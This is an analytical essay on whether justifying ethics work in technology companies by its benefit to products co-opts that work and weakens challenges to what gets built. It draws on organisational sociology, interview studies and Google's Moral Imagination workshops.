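# Co-optation of ethical reflection as product value in technology firms

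## Ethics work in technology firms and the meaning of co-optation

Many technology companies employ people to work on the ethics of what the company builds. Much of their work is persuasion, because other people design and launch the products, and they often argue that attention to ethics makes a better product. This argument wins support, but critics see a risk of co-optation, in which the company absorbs a critical activity so that it serves the company's existing aims and stops challenging them. A co-opted ethics team could still find faults in a product but no longer be able to ask whether the company should make it.

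Suppose a team at a messaging company is building a feature that infers users' moods from what they type and how fast they type it, so that the app can choose what to show them next. In testing, the team finds that the feature misreads older users and people writing in a second language much more often than other users. Everyone agrees that this is unfair and needs fixing. Then one of the engineers asks whether the feature should exist. She points out that users never asked the app to track their moods, and that a company that knows when people are low will sooner or later use that knowledge in a way they would not like.

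The accuracy gap and the engineer's question are both ethical concerns, but only the first can be fixed within the project. The team can collect more data from the people the feature misreads and retrain the model, so that the feature works for more customers. Retraining doesn't resolve the engineer's question, and if anything it makes the problem worse, because a feature that can read everyone accurately also intrudes on them all. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) describes a seminar where the researcher Emanuel Moss, who has interviewed ethics staff across Silicon Valley, made the general point that many of the most persistent social effects of technology come from "products that work exactly as intended".

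The engineer has challenged the product's direction, which includes what to build, for whom and for what purpose, and whether to build it at all. Green (2021) argues in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that ethics in the industry mostly concerns how to build technology better and seldom addresses whether to build it.

### Who decides what to build

Executives decide which markets the company is in, how much money a project gets and, often, when it must launch. The central figure below them is the product manager, who coordinates the work on a product from idea to release. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They described product managers as gathering a product's resources and being accountable for whether there is time for extra work. If a fairness evaluation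 needs a new dataset and nobody has set money aside for ethics work, the ethics worker may have to persuade the product team to pay for it from the project's budget.

Engineers, designers and researchers have much more say over how a product works than over whether it gets built. They are often the first to see a problem, as in the mood case. But individual engineers rarely have the power to change a company's strategy, as Green points out, and executives can keep them from learning the full scope of a controversial project. Company lawyers have firmer authority because courts and regulators back it, and they can hold up a launch that would break the law. But if the mood feature is legal, they have no particular reason to take up the engineer's question.

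Ethics staff often work between the lawyers and the product teams. According to *Too Big a Word*, an essay from the research institute Data & Society, their duties include coordinating review boards, checking products against the company's public principles, and responding to colleagues and the public about the social effects of its products. They mostly lack the power to say no. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted leaders to give them authority to require changes before a launch. Most of this account comes from ethics staff, and product managers might describe the work differently. The researchers also approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

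Companies commit to their choices in planning documents, and many use objectives and key results, or OKRs. An objective is a goal stated in plain words, and its key results are a few measurable outcomes that the team uses to judge its progress, usually after a quarter. The objective behind the mood feature might be to make the app feel more personal, with a rise in daily use as a key result. Some companies also have "North Star" metrics, headline figures such as user engagement that every team is supposed to raise. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues he was advised early on that if he could ever get the chief executive to tie a North Star metric to ethics or fairness, it would change everything.

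The product manager then writes a product requirements document, which covers the problem, the intended users, what the feature must do and how the team will measure success. The accuracy gap is easy to include: the product manager adds a requirement that error rates for different groups of users stay within some margin of each other, and somebody gets the task. The engineer's question has no obvious place there, since the product manager writes the document assuming that the feature will exist. To act on the question, somebody would have to go back to the objective, or to the executive who approved it.

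The last step is the launch review, where legal, privacy, security and other staff check whether the product is ready for release. Ethics staff may or may not attend. Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director at a large technology company who did not work on ethics and had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that launches had their own reviews and metrics, and that small teams could not keep auditing every product. Academics had criticised the company, including his part of the business, several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The ethics workers said that product teams often came to them only after training a model and shortly before deploying it. Ethics workers who had joined at the idea stage found that their suggestions could still shape a product's direction.

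Timing therefore matters a good deal to the engineer in the mood case. If she raises her question in the week when the team drafts its objectives, the meeting will be awkward. By the launch review, the same question would mean discarding months of finished work, and her colleagues would lose whatever they were hoping to get from the launch.

### How ethics roles arose

Ethics jobs multiplied in Silicon Valley in the late 2010s, after a run of scandals. In 2016 ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data to target political advertising, and that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. Companies and other organisations responded by publishing statements of principle.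 Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of this kind on AI, in which the number rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018.

Companies also hired people to put the principles into effect. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) calls them "ethics owners", and nearly all of the 17 people interviewed for it cited outside pressure as a primary reason for these roles. Their titles included responsible AI lead, ethical AI practice lead and civil liberties lead. Some had been engineers, while others came from law, social science or the humanities. *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020), a later report on the same occupation, attributes its difficulties to the fact that the industry is good at solutions that work at any scale, while ethical harms depend on highly specific contexts.

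Ethics work takes several forms, of which checklists are probably the cheapest. Software toolkits can compare a model's performance across demographic groups, which is how the mood team might have found its accuracy gap. Review boards check proposed products, or their engineering documents, against the company's principles. Companies also run training courses and workshops, such as Google's Moral Imagination workshops, and some place ethics staff in product teams so that they hear about projects early.

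Part of the trouble is that "ethics" means different things in these firms. Data & Society distinguishes four meanings: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. The accuracy gap in the mood feature could come under any of them. The engineer's question is mainly one of moral justice, the kind Data & Society thinks a company's internal resources are least equipped to consider. In the same essay, Data & Society still defends internal procedure, arguing that without it the bold aims of outside critics would probably never become anything a company could carry out or answer for.

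### Selznick's concept of co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick established co-optation as a concept in the study of organisations with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal-era US government agency that produced electricity and had promised to involve local people in its decisions. When powerful outside interests, including the region's established farm organisations, put pressure on the agency, it brought them in. According to the retelling in *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018), admitting these interests to the leadership diverted the agency from its original goals.

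Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In informal co-optation, the organisation shares power but keeps quiet about it, because giving way to pressure looks improper. In formal co-optation, it shares the public symbols of authority or the administrative burdens, "but without an actual transfer of power".

In the Tennessee case, the agency's purposes gave way to those of the outsiders it brought in, whereas critics of tech ethics worry that critics who join a technology firm would lose sight of their own purposes. That is closer to Selznick's formal co-optation, since the ethics employee has a title and a review process to run but no vote on what the company makes. Later work has taken up this side of the idea. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) describes co-optation as a method by which leaders invite others to share power while seeking to keep their own hold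 on it. In Green's account, an institution adopts elements of its critics' case, often gaining their support and a better image, without meaningfully acting on their demands or giving them authority to decide.

Co-optation does not have to be planned, although both of these accounts tend to imply that someone in charge intended it. It requires that the critical activity come to serve the organisation's existing aims and stop challenging them. An ethics team that closes the accuracy gap serves the company and helps its users, but the company has not co-opted the team if it can still press the engineer's question.

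### Ethics washing, decoupling and suppression

Three other complaints about corporate ethics are easy to confuse with co-optation. The first is ethics washing, a term Green uses for adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation. The messaging company would be ethics washing if it published principles on emotional privacy, mainly for journalists and legislators to read, and carried on as before. Co-optation doesn't need an audience and can happen in a meeting that outsiders never hear about.

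Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's stated policies and what it does. Ali and colleagues, who take the idea from organisational sociology, distinguish policies that have little bearing on daily practice from policies that people carry out but that are only loosely connected to their intended results. Both kinds keep ethics separate from product development. The messaging company, for example, might require an ethics review for any feature that infers emotion and never hold one, or it might hold the review, file the form and change nothing.

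Co-optation is nearly the reverse of a gap between policy and practice, because it happens when ethics work gets close to product development. Ethics staff try to build their work into product development to close that gap, but that is also where they face the most pressure to serve the company's aims.

Suppression is the easiest of these problems to recognise. A manager tells the engineer to drop the subject, or takes her off the project. Green cites Google, which expanded its review of research papers on "sensitive topics" and told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" about its products. A silenced critic still knows that she disagrees, whereas a co-opted one may have stopped noticing that she does, or may still notice but have nowhere to raise it.

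None of this requires bad faith. Suppose everyone involved with the mood feature means well. An ethics employee reports the accuracy gap, the product manager finds money for new data, and the launch reviewers are proud to approve a fairer feature. Nobody refuses to consider the engineer's question, but nobody is responsible for it, no metric tracks it, and it isn't on any meeting's agenda. After a while she puts her effort into the accuracy work, where she can get something done. Metcalf and colleagues, who criticize the industry's approach, see no reason to doubt that people inside these companies are trying to do good, ethical work.

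Sincerity also makes co-optation hard to detect. Neither the launch of the mood feature nor the engineer's silence would prove it, because the team may have considered her argument and disagreed, and she may have changed her mind. The relevant evidence is her capacity to challenge, meaning whether she can in practice question the product's direction, get a hearing and affect the decision without undue harm to herself.

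Product-value framing may weaken that capacity. It means justifying ethics work by its benefits to the product or the business, such as better quality, more trust, faster growth or lower risk. An ethics employee uses it when telling the product manager that older users will abandon an app that misreads them. This may well be true and useful to say, but it may also lead everyone to expect a product or business reason every time, and the engineer has none to offer.

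Whether voluntary participation in ethics activities protects employees' ability to challenge decisions depends partly on who makes the choice, which may be the individual, the team or the manager. An engineer who chooses to attend a workshop may speak more openly there than one who is ordered to go. But if her product manager can decline the workshop for the whole team, the person with the most to lose from her question also decides whether she gets an occasion to ask it.

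## Why arguing from product value might weaken ethical challenge

The argument against product-value framing starts from the framing's dependence on business results. An ethics employee might tell a product manager that a fix will keep customers. If the company later learns that nobody leaves over the problem, that reason for the fix is gone, even though users are as badly off as before.

1. Product value gives a company a reason to act on an ethical concern only where acting also benefits the product or the business.
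2. Ethics and product value part most often over a product's direction, because acting on that kind of concern tends to mean giving up revenue, customers or finished work.
3. So people who rely on product-value reasons will often have nothing to offer when the concern is about direction.

Step 1 is close to a truism. Step 2 is a generalization with exceptions in both directions. A company can save money by cancelling a product that would have ended in court, and a fix that leaves the direction unchanged can cost more than it returns, such as hiring moderators for a language with few paying users.

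Even if all three steps hold, they show that arguing from product value has limits, not that it does harm. A business argument that cannot stop a bad product leaves the company no worse than it was, unless using it also makes other arguments harder to use. Critics therefore need to explain how that could happen, and there are at least four possible explanations.

### Filtering, translation, self-censorship and legitimation

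The simplest explanation is filtering, in which the company acts only on concerns that are profitable to address, because the product manager has a fixed budget and judges every request by what it will do for the product. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) notes that individual technology workers often lack the power to decide, and that those who have it often follow financial incentives. If so, filtering would happen however ethics staff made their case, and they may argue from product value because of it.

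A moral concern can also lose content when someone translates it into a matter of quality. Suppose a designer of a children's game objects that it takes advantage of players too young to understand what they are spending. To get the objection onto the team's task list, she rewrites it as a problem of refund requests and bad reviews. The team adds clearer price labels and closes the task when refund requests fall. But refund requests would also fall if each purchase were too small for parents to notice.

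Employees can censor themselves without being threatened. An employee with ten minutes in a planning meeting will use them on an issue she can win, and after a few refusals she knows which issues those are. Pay and promotion encourage the same choice. According to an article on ethics staff excerpted by MediaWell, a digest of research on media and technology, a moral victory can look like a punishment while ethically questionable products earn bonuses.

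Legitimation means that the ethics exercise lends approval to the company's existing aims. A product that has passed an ethics review carries an endorsement, even if the reviewers never discussed whether it should exist. Anyone who objects afterwards has to explain why the reviewers let it through.

These mechanisms weaken ethical challenge to different degrees. With filtering alone, staff still raise the concern and somebody has to refuse it, so an outsider could later count the refusals. With self-censorship, staff don't raise the concern, so there is no refusal to count. With translation, some refusals are recorded as successes.

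### Twenty concerns

Suppose the ethics staff at a company notice 20 concerns in a year, 12 serious and 8 minor. Acting on them would pay for itself in 7 of the serious cases and 5 of the minor ones.

| | Acting pays | Acting does not pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious concerns | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Minor concerns | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

On these figures, a company that acts on ethical concerns only when doing so is profitable will deal with 12 of the 20 its ethics staff raise, or 60%. It will deal with 7 of the serious concerns and leave 5. Choosing 12 concerns at random would cover 7.2 serious ones on average, so the product-value rule is no better than chance at finding the concerns that matter. If every concern takes about the same effort, a company that started with the most serious could have dealt with all 12 serious concerns instead.

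Now suppose the same 20 concerns come up the next year, but staff have learned to raise only those that are profitable to address. They raise 12, and the company adopts all 12. The adoption rate rises from 60% to 100%, but the same 5 serious concerns remain unaddressed. In the first year, an auditor could have found 8 refusals, 5 of them over serious concerns, and asked about them. In the second year, there are no refusals to find, and the company can report 100% adoption in its annual report.

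The result depends heavily on how often serious concerns are also profitable to act on. If acting had been profitable in 11 of the 12 serious cases, the rule would be nearly harmless, and most of the worry would go away. The example can't show how large this overlap is in real companies, or whether the remaining concerns are mainly about direction.

### What ethics owners take for granted

Metcalf and colleagues' work on "ethics owners" is the most direct study of these pressures. They interviewed 17 people at established companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California. Two were outspoken workers with no supervisory duties, and the rest led teams or had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs. The researchers also sat in on meetings of ethics owners and drew on company documents and their own earlier fieldwork. Many interviewees said the eventual benefit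 of ethics would be a better product, because ethics would require deeper reviews and more rounds of revision.

Metcalf and colleagues trace this way of talking to three assumptions the industry mostly takes for granted. One is meritocracy, the belief that success reflects ability and that people who are good at one thing will be good at others. On this view, the engineers who built a successful product are also the right people to judge its ethics. Interviewees sometimes presented engineers as best placed to say whether a feared harm was technically realistic, which left engineers free to dismiss it. The same belief made it easy to dismiss legislators who got technical details wrong.

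Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A management consultant told the researchers that an AI system would cause no trouble if its makers had curated the data, checked it for fairness and reduced its biases. If ethical problems come from imperfect technology, then making a product more ethical means making it better, which naturally leads people to argue for ethics in terms of product value. But on this view, a product that works perfectly cannot be an ethical problem, which rules out objections like the engineer's to the mood-inference feature.

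The third assumption, market fundamentalism, is that markets will recognise and reward the best solutions, so ethics should not hurt the bottom line. A senior research leader said that an ethics process has to add value in the eyes of the people using it, or they "literally won't do it, because they don't have to". An executive worried that a company that followed rules its rivals ignored would put itself at a disadvantage. Another interviewee thought that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

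When people doing ethics work adopt these assumptions, they stop questioning them, which Metcalf and colleagues call absorption. They add that ethics owners work in cultures that reward fast, measurable work, "ratcheting down the capacity to object".

The study is good evidence of how ethics owners talk and what obstacles they face. It is weaker on cause, because it has no comparison group of ethics staff who argued on moral grounds, so it can't show whether they were heard more or less. People with little power to object may argue from product value because nothing else works, in which case the framing is a result of weak ethical challenge rather than its cause. Some interviewees also saw the conflict clearly. One engineer said outright that the industry is not a meritocracy, and she and the management consultant both expected ethics to require some financial or organisational sacrifice.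 Their views are some evidence against the claim that talk of better products blinds people to the cases where ethics costs money.

The record is also biased. Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, so researchers are least likely to hear about successful challenges to direction.

### Critics who change the system they criticise

The idea that institutions survive by absorbing their critics is much older than tech ethics. Its best-known modern version comes from the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello in *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999). They argue that capitalism cannot motivate people by profit alone, so it also needs a moral account of why the work is worth doing, and it takes much of that account from its critics. In the 1960s, critics in France complained that work was rigid, hierarchical and deadening. By the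 1990s, management writers were recommending flat teams, project-based work and personal autonomy, and many employees had more freedom at work but less security.

In Boltanski and Chiapello's account, absorbing criticism involves real concessions. Employees did get more autonomy, and the critics lost influence because part of their complaint had been met. A technology company could likewise make its products fairer and become harder to criticise as a result. But Boltanski and Chiapello were writing about a whole economic system over decades, and we can't tell from their theory whether the same thing happens in a product team over a quarter.

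In *Economies of Virtue*, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) apply a similar argument to AI ethics and reach a harsher conclusion. They write that ethics as used by large technology companies is worse than useless, because it more often than not enables business as usual. They also describe a profession forming around the criticism, with former critics earning a living by training specialists who will supposedly do AI better. They partly include themselves, since their collection began with a research grant of A$9,000 and they had noticed that AI ethics was a very fundable topic.

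NanoSoc, a publicly funded research project in Belgium, offers a more concrete case. It began in Flanders in 2006 as an attempt to bring social concerns into nanotechnology while the field was still young. The social scientists who ran it asked nanoscientists, citizens and other interested groups which lines of development were likely and which were desirable, so the field's direction was up for discussion from the start. The organisers argued that decisions would be better if they took in as many viewpoints as possible, which was a case based on quality.

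Van Oudheusden (2014) reports in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation* that the project had no tangible effect on strategic decisions at the two research centres involved. There was no formal follow-up study, but the organisers acknowledged the shortcoming, and some of the scientists had been enthusiastic throughout. Van Oudheusden suggests that the insistence on quality was partly to blame because it left open what "better" meant and who would decide. The organisers also kept appealing to cooperation when participants' interests conflicted. Green similarly sees the main dispute in tech ethics as one over what ethics involves and who gets to define it.

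The case supports critics of product-value framing less than it first appears to. Van Oudheusden complains that the quality argument did not address what decision-makers wanted, including support for short-term commitments they had already made. He advises advocates of responsible innovation, the movement to bring society's needs and values into research, to deliver some quick and useful results, which is closer to recommending product-value framing than objecting to it. He also thinks the project was aimed too low, at laboratory scientists, when other people made the larger decisions.

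Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, describes how the backlash against ethics washing has led to "ethics bashing", in which people treat ethics itself as a cover story, as though moral philosophy were the same thing as an ethics board. In her view, moral philosophy is a form of inquiry that people can use to question any practice, including ethics boards, and its value does not depend on its usefulness to a company. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that blaming AI can hide how much people are responsible for its behavior.

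Bietti's distinction separates a company's reason for ethical reflection from the reflection itself. A company may pay for reflection because it expects better products, and the reflection may still reach conclusions the company did not expect. Whether anyone can act on those conclusions depends on who has the power to decide.

### The case for arguing from product value

Adding a business reason to a moral one does not logically weaken the case. An employee who argues that a feature is unfair and will also lose customers keeps the moral argument and adds one that the product manager has to listen to. If the business reason turns out to be false, the moral reason still stands. Critics therefore have to argue that people and organisations don't work this way, because a manager who has got used to business reasons may stop counting moral ones. Some experiments have tested whether this happens.

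Declining to make the business case also harms users. In the invented example, 7 serious concerns get fixed because fixing them is profitable. An ethics employee who thought it beneath her to mention money might fail to get several of those fixed, without getting any of the other 5 fixed either.

Evidence also suggests that a value can keep its meaning when it is translated into technical terms. The information scientist Katie Shilton spent several years studying a university engineering laboratory that used mobile phones to collect data about people's lives. The team came to agree on privacy, consent, equity and "forgetting" (not keeping all data for ever), and then built features to match. In *Finding Values Levers*, Shilton uses the term "values levers" for the practices that opened up conversations about these values and helped engineers accept social values as design criteria.

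A rule that deletes old data still serves the value behind it, whatever the engineers call it. This suggests testing a translation by checking whether the restated concern leads to the same remedy. In the children's game, it did not. Shilton's case is limited because it comes from a university laboratory, which has no quarterly revenue target. Her engineers also agreed that the values mattered in themselves, so the case supports ethics work inside design more than arguing from profit.

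The closest defence of product-value framing comes from research on employees who want to change their organisations without leaving them. Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully call them "tempered radicals" and, in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995), define them as people committed both to their organisation and to a cause that may be at odds with its culture. Meyerson's *The Tempered Radicals* (2004) recommends that they learn to express their aims in language that those in power accept. One of her examples, an employee at an automotive technology company, relied on long-term financial arguments whenever he pushed for greener technology.

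Her fullest example is from Hewlett-Packard in the late 1990s, where Barbara Waugh, a director in the company's research laboratory, was planning a conference on environmental sustainability. The subject was so unfamiliar that one top executive assumed it was about sustaining profits. After she had spent eight months planning it, the company cancelled all conferences to save money. Several of her speakers worked for important customers, so Waugh renamed the event a "customer visit" to find business value in sustainable development, and told interested employees they could come.

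In September 1998, 150 people attended the two-day event. They heard about the profitability of green thinking and also heard a talk on how global corporations destroy indigenous cultures. By 2004, about 500 employees belonged to a sustainability network that grew out of the event, and the company gave preference to suppliers with sound environmental practices. Waugh wrote that the group could now call in the chief executive and ask him to account for the company's record.

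Here a business reason gave people a place to say things that had no business reason behind them, and it left them more able to challenge than before. Meyerson also thinks that small victories may be the best protection against co-optation, because they remind people what they care about. The story is limited as evidence, since Waugh is the main witness and the account does not mention a product that the company dropped. Waugh was also prepared to risk her job, and she never believed her own cover story, which she called smoke and mirrors, but someone who has used the business case for ten years may have come to believe it.

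*Tempered Radicalism*, a CGO Insights briefing from Simmons University, observes that women who learn to be insiders may become less likely to use their position to push for wider change. It also describes a senior manager at a medical equipment company whose male colleagues kept shouting over her. She told them she would not waste her time there unless they started to listen to each other. The president then took responsibility for running better meetings, so she got the remedy she needed without having to mention that she was the only woman at her level.

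A last defence of arguing from product value is to take a longer view. Zimmer and colleagues (2022) argue that responsible AI has long-term financial value, and harms that seem to cost a company nothing this quarter may well cost it money over ten years, through regulation, lost trust or staff who leave. Acting on some of the 5 serious concerns in the example would then be profitable. But the managers who decide often work to quarterly targets, and may be in another job by the time the company loses money. Some harms never cost the company anything, particularly when they fall on people who are not its customers.

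### What each side has to show

Critics have to show that product-value framing makes ethics staff challenge a product's direction less often, or less effectively, than they otherwise would. Showing that such challenges are rare isn't enough, because the staff may lack power whatever arguments they use. Critics also have to say what evidence would count against their claim. If they treat every concern a company rejects as suppression and every concern it accepts as co-optation, no evidence could clear a company.

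Defenders of arguing from product value have an equally difficult task. They need cases where people earned credibility by improving products and then used it, with some success, to question a product's purpose. A long list of improvements that ethics staff have won doesn't help them, because critics expect those improvements too.

The invented example can be extended to show where the two sides disagree. Suppose that staff who argued only on moral grounds would win 4 of the 12 serious cases, 2 among the 7 that pay and 2 among the 5 that don't. Adding the business case wins all 7 that pay. The company then acts on 9 serious concerns if the moral arguments keep their force, and on 7 if the business case drives them out. Both figures are higher than 4, so the framing does some good either way. But critics can argue that it may have kept the company from acting on the only 2 concerns it would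 have addressed without a profit, and that one product nobody should have built might do more harm than several repairs prevent.

The two sides therefore make different predictions about the available evidence. The table below omits a high adoption rate because both sides predict it.

| Evidence | If product-value framing weakens challenge | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments that teams write in ethics workshops | Teams change how the product works, even after doubting its purpose | Some teams narrow, redirect or stop a project |
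| Interviews with ethics staff | Staff name serious concerns they no longer raise, and veterans raise fewer about direction than newcomers | Staff describe using past product successes to get a hearing on direction |
| Experiments on moral and business reasons | Adding a business reason lowers support for acting when it doesn't pay | Support is at least as high as with the moral reason alone |
| Surveys and team studies | Practitioners question purpose less where ethics has to show business value | They question it as often there as elsewhere |
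| Voluntary and mandatory programmes | Teams with the most at stake stay away when they can | Volunteers include those teams, and speak freely about direction |
| Company cases | Direction changes only when outsiders, the law or organised employees raise the cost | Ethics staff sometimes change direction by argument, at a cost to the company |

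## Evidence from ethics workshops at Google

Between 2019 and 2025, facilitators at Google ran more than 70 Moral Imagination workshops, in which about 1,000 people from product and research teams discussed the ethics of what they were building. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, describe 24 ways these workshops can fail. One, which they call "co-optation risk", is that ethics presented as good for the product may lose its ability to challenge the product's direction.

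The people raising this worry know the problem at first hand, because they spent years persuading engineers that ethics would help them. They are also judging their own programme. All seven authors worked for Google or Google DeepMind during the research, and three own stock in the parent company, Alphabet.

### From the intake talk to written commitments

A team lead, product manager or other team member usually requests the workshop, which lasts one or two days. The facilitators first hold an intake talk with that person to learn about the project and the team and to agree on the workshop's purpose. They then write a "technomoral scenario", a story about the team's technology in the future. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version in which the story took place five or ten years ahead and ended on a cliffhanger.

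Participants play people with a stake in the technology, such as users, regulators or people trying to misuse it, and describe the technology from that person's point of view. If the team building the invented mood-inference feature took part, one engineer might play an employer who wants to buy the mood data, and another a user whose app has inferred that she is feeling low. The exercise is meant to show engineers how much their usual view of the project leaves out.

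The team then deliberates. Facilitators ask which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what the team is responsible for and what it is unsure about. They present ideas such as fairness, autonomy and dignity in plain language, because they found in early workshops that philosophical vocabulary put engineers off.

Finally, the team writes Responsibility Objectives, concrete commitments it can add to its OKRs or product requirements document. Lange and colleagues say that these specify investigations, design changes or review processes. An investigation could address a question about direction. For example, the mood team could commit to finding out whether users want an app to track their moods at all, and to dropping the feature if they don't. But an objective about error rates would be much easier to write.

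The programme's stated ambition goes beyond improving products. Facilitators invite teams to consider whether they are solving the right problem, and for whom, and whether they should abandon some of their aims. In 2023, Lange and colleagues gave a reason to think that teams could act on their answers. They described large technology companies as networks of largely autonomous teams that decide what problems to work on before passing recommendations up to managers. They said the workshops typically took place early, when a team was still exploring ideas or building prototypes.

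This account is more favorable than that of the ethics workers who told Ali and colleagues that they were consulted late. If it is accurate for Google, the workshops reach people who can change a product's direction while doing so is still easy.

### Epistemic trust and the ways to lose it

Lange and colleagues drew on workshop documents, including scenarios, worksheets and draft objectives, and on notes that facilitators wrote at the time and in debriefs afterwards. The first author, Benjamin Lange, also interviewed facilitators and some participants, held group interviews with the facilitation team, and observed 10 workshops without taking part.

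From these they chose a varied set of well-documented workshops to study closely, and picked out "critical incidents", such as moments when the discussion stalled, someone dismissed ethics as irrelevant, or a team reduced its responsibility to a superficial commitment. They coded the incidents, grouped the codes into types of failure, and looked through the wider set of workshops for the same patterns and for exceptions. They describe the results as practitioner hypotheses and don't say how often each failure occurred.

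The list is organised around epistemic trust, the degree to which practitioners regard a workshop, its facilitators and its content as credible and worth taking seriously. This trust has five dimensions.

| Dimension | What participants need to find | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The ethical content bears on their own project | Talk of "fairness" never reaches a technical choice |
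| Inclusivity | Junior and non-technical people can speak and disagree | Senior engineers dominate the discussion |
| Agency | The ethical questions are theirs to answer | Participants pass responsibility to the lawyers |
| Authority | The facilitators know enough to be worth hearing | A facilitator gets the system's architecture wrong |
| Alignment | Ethics supports their work and connects to it | Participants see ethics as a brake on innovation |

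Of the 24 failures, 20 belong to a single dimension. The other 4 come from conflicts between two dimensions, as when a facilitator calls on quiet people to include everyone, and they give reluctant one-line answers because they feel forced.

The scheme favours ethical reflection that agrees with the team's goals. It counts a workshop as relevant when practitioners see ethical reflection as enhancing their core objectives, and as having an alignment problem when they see ethics as an obstacle. But ethics sometimes is an obstacle. If the mood team decided on ethical grounds not to build the feature, it would be abandoning its main objective, and a facilitator who applied the scheme too literally might record a failure. Arguably, a team that changes its mind also changes its objectives, so ethics and objectives would be aligned again, but the new objectives might not match what the team's managers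 had asked for.

### Co-optation risk

Facilitators get busy people's attention by connecting ethics to something the team already wants, which strengthens alignment. But a team's goals largely reflect management's priorities, so ethical reflection can end up serving those priorities instead of the practitioners' own sense of responsibility, which weakens agency. Lange and colleagues write that when people value ethics mainly as "good for the product", it "may lose capacity to challenge product direction". They add that if facilitators treat alignment as endorsement of the team's objectives, the trust they have earned can lend those objectives legitimacy.

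This finding rests on group interviews in which the facilitation team identified the problem as a persistent structural tension. Lange and colleagues illustrate other failures on their list with five anonymised episodes from workshops, but none is about co-optation risk. They also do not compare teams that heard about product benefits with teams that heard only moral reasons. The paper therefore shows that experienced facilitators think the problem is real, but not how often it happens or whether the product-benefit framing causes it.

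The facilitators' opinion still deserves some weight, because they had reason to present the programme well and yet volunteered that its success with engineers could undermine its purpose.

A co-opted workshop would look much like a good one, with engaged participants and commitments in the project plan. The paper's appendix, a guide for facilitators, pairs each failure with warning signs and a remedy. A facilitator could see or hear most of the signs, such as eye-rolling, silent junior staff or someone saying there is no time for this. But the signs given for co-optation risk, that ethics has become instrumental and lost its critical capacity, only restate the problem. The suggested remedy is to "maintain space to challenge project direction", which restates the goal.

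A more useful sign of co-optation would be that none of the commitments a team writes question the project's purpose. Lange and colleagues had draft objectives among their documents, so they could have counted how many questioned a purpose, but they don't report a count.

They link the risk to two of their nine design principles and call both only partial remedies. One, deliberative ownership, makes participants responsible for ethical reasoning, while facilitators ask questions and avoid giving verdicts. This should make it harder for a team to treat ethics as someone else's job, but it doesn't give the team more authority over what it builds.

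Under the other principle, goal transparency, facilitators should agree on the workshop's aims openly at intake and bring out any differences between their goals and the team's. An honest intake talk could establish that the project's purpose is open to question. But under the same principle, facilitators should also explain how ethical reflection connects to the team's priorities, which is where the risk came from. Lange and colleagues think the teams' freedom to choose the workshop may also help, though again only in part.

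### Inviting doubt while offering help

The method asks facilitators to invite a team to consider giving up some of its aims, which is in tension with its instruction to present ethics as "a resource for achieving team objectives well".

One episode shows why the facilitators offer help first. In a workshop with a team working on core computing infrastructure, an engineer said that ethics was subjective and asked whether the facilitators had come to impose constraints from outside. The facilitators, who later gathered that earlier corporate training had left people suspicious, stopped to explain that the workshop was not there to punish anyone and that the scenario gave the team a chance to examine its own design choices. People who had been guarded began to join in. If the facilitators had opened by asking whether the project should exist, they would probably have lost the team's cooperation.

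So the facilitators may just be offering help first and leaving the harder questions until they have earned some trust. One described this as "earning the right to push back". This resembles the defence of tempered radicals, who use business language to get a hearing for other concerns.

The plan's weakness is that the opening offer can limit later discussion. A facilitator who has promised in the morning that ethics will help the team reach its objectives may find it awkward to ask in the afternoon whether those objectives are worth reaching. Some of the appendix's advice also leads away from that question. When a team says it has no time, the guide suggests connecting ethics to the current sprint (a short cycle of planned work) and presenting it as a way to reduce risk, which is a plain example of framing ethics as product value.

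When participants call something "a policy decision", the guide tells facilitators to bring them back to what the team can influence. This is sensible advice for people who are making excuses. But whether to build a product often really is someone else's decision, and a team that keeps to what it can influence will mostly discuss how the product works. The discussion might be thoughtful and still not address the question raised by the engineer in the mood case.

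Facilitators have more influence over who speaks. In another workshop, a senior manager took over the conversation early and presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions already made. During time set aside for individual reflection, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat. The junior members mostly deferred to him. The facilitators then had everyone write down their answers before anyone spoke, called on junior members by name, and gently redirected the manager when he spoke for others. By the afternoon, the junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged his earlier points.

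Without those changes, the workshop might have served mainly to approve what the manager had already decided. The junior engineers were heard, which is part of the capacity to challenge. But facilitators can control the order of speaking only for the day, and the manager remains after they leave. Lange and colleagues don't say whether the team reopened any of the decisions, or how the manager treated the junior engineers afterwards.

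### Commitments that fit the plan

According to Lange and colleagues, workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect afterward. Where teams put Responsibility Objectives into their OKRs or requirements documents, the facilitators saw signs of continued attention in later project discussions. They consider this link to project documents a primary determinant of lasting impact.

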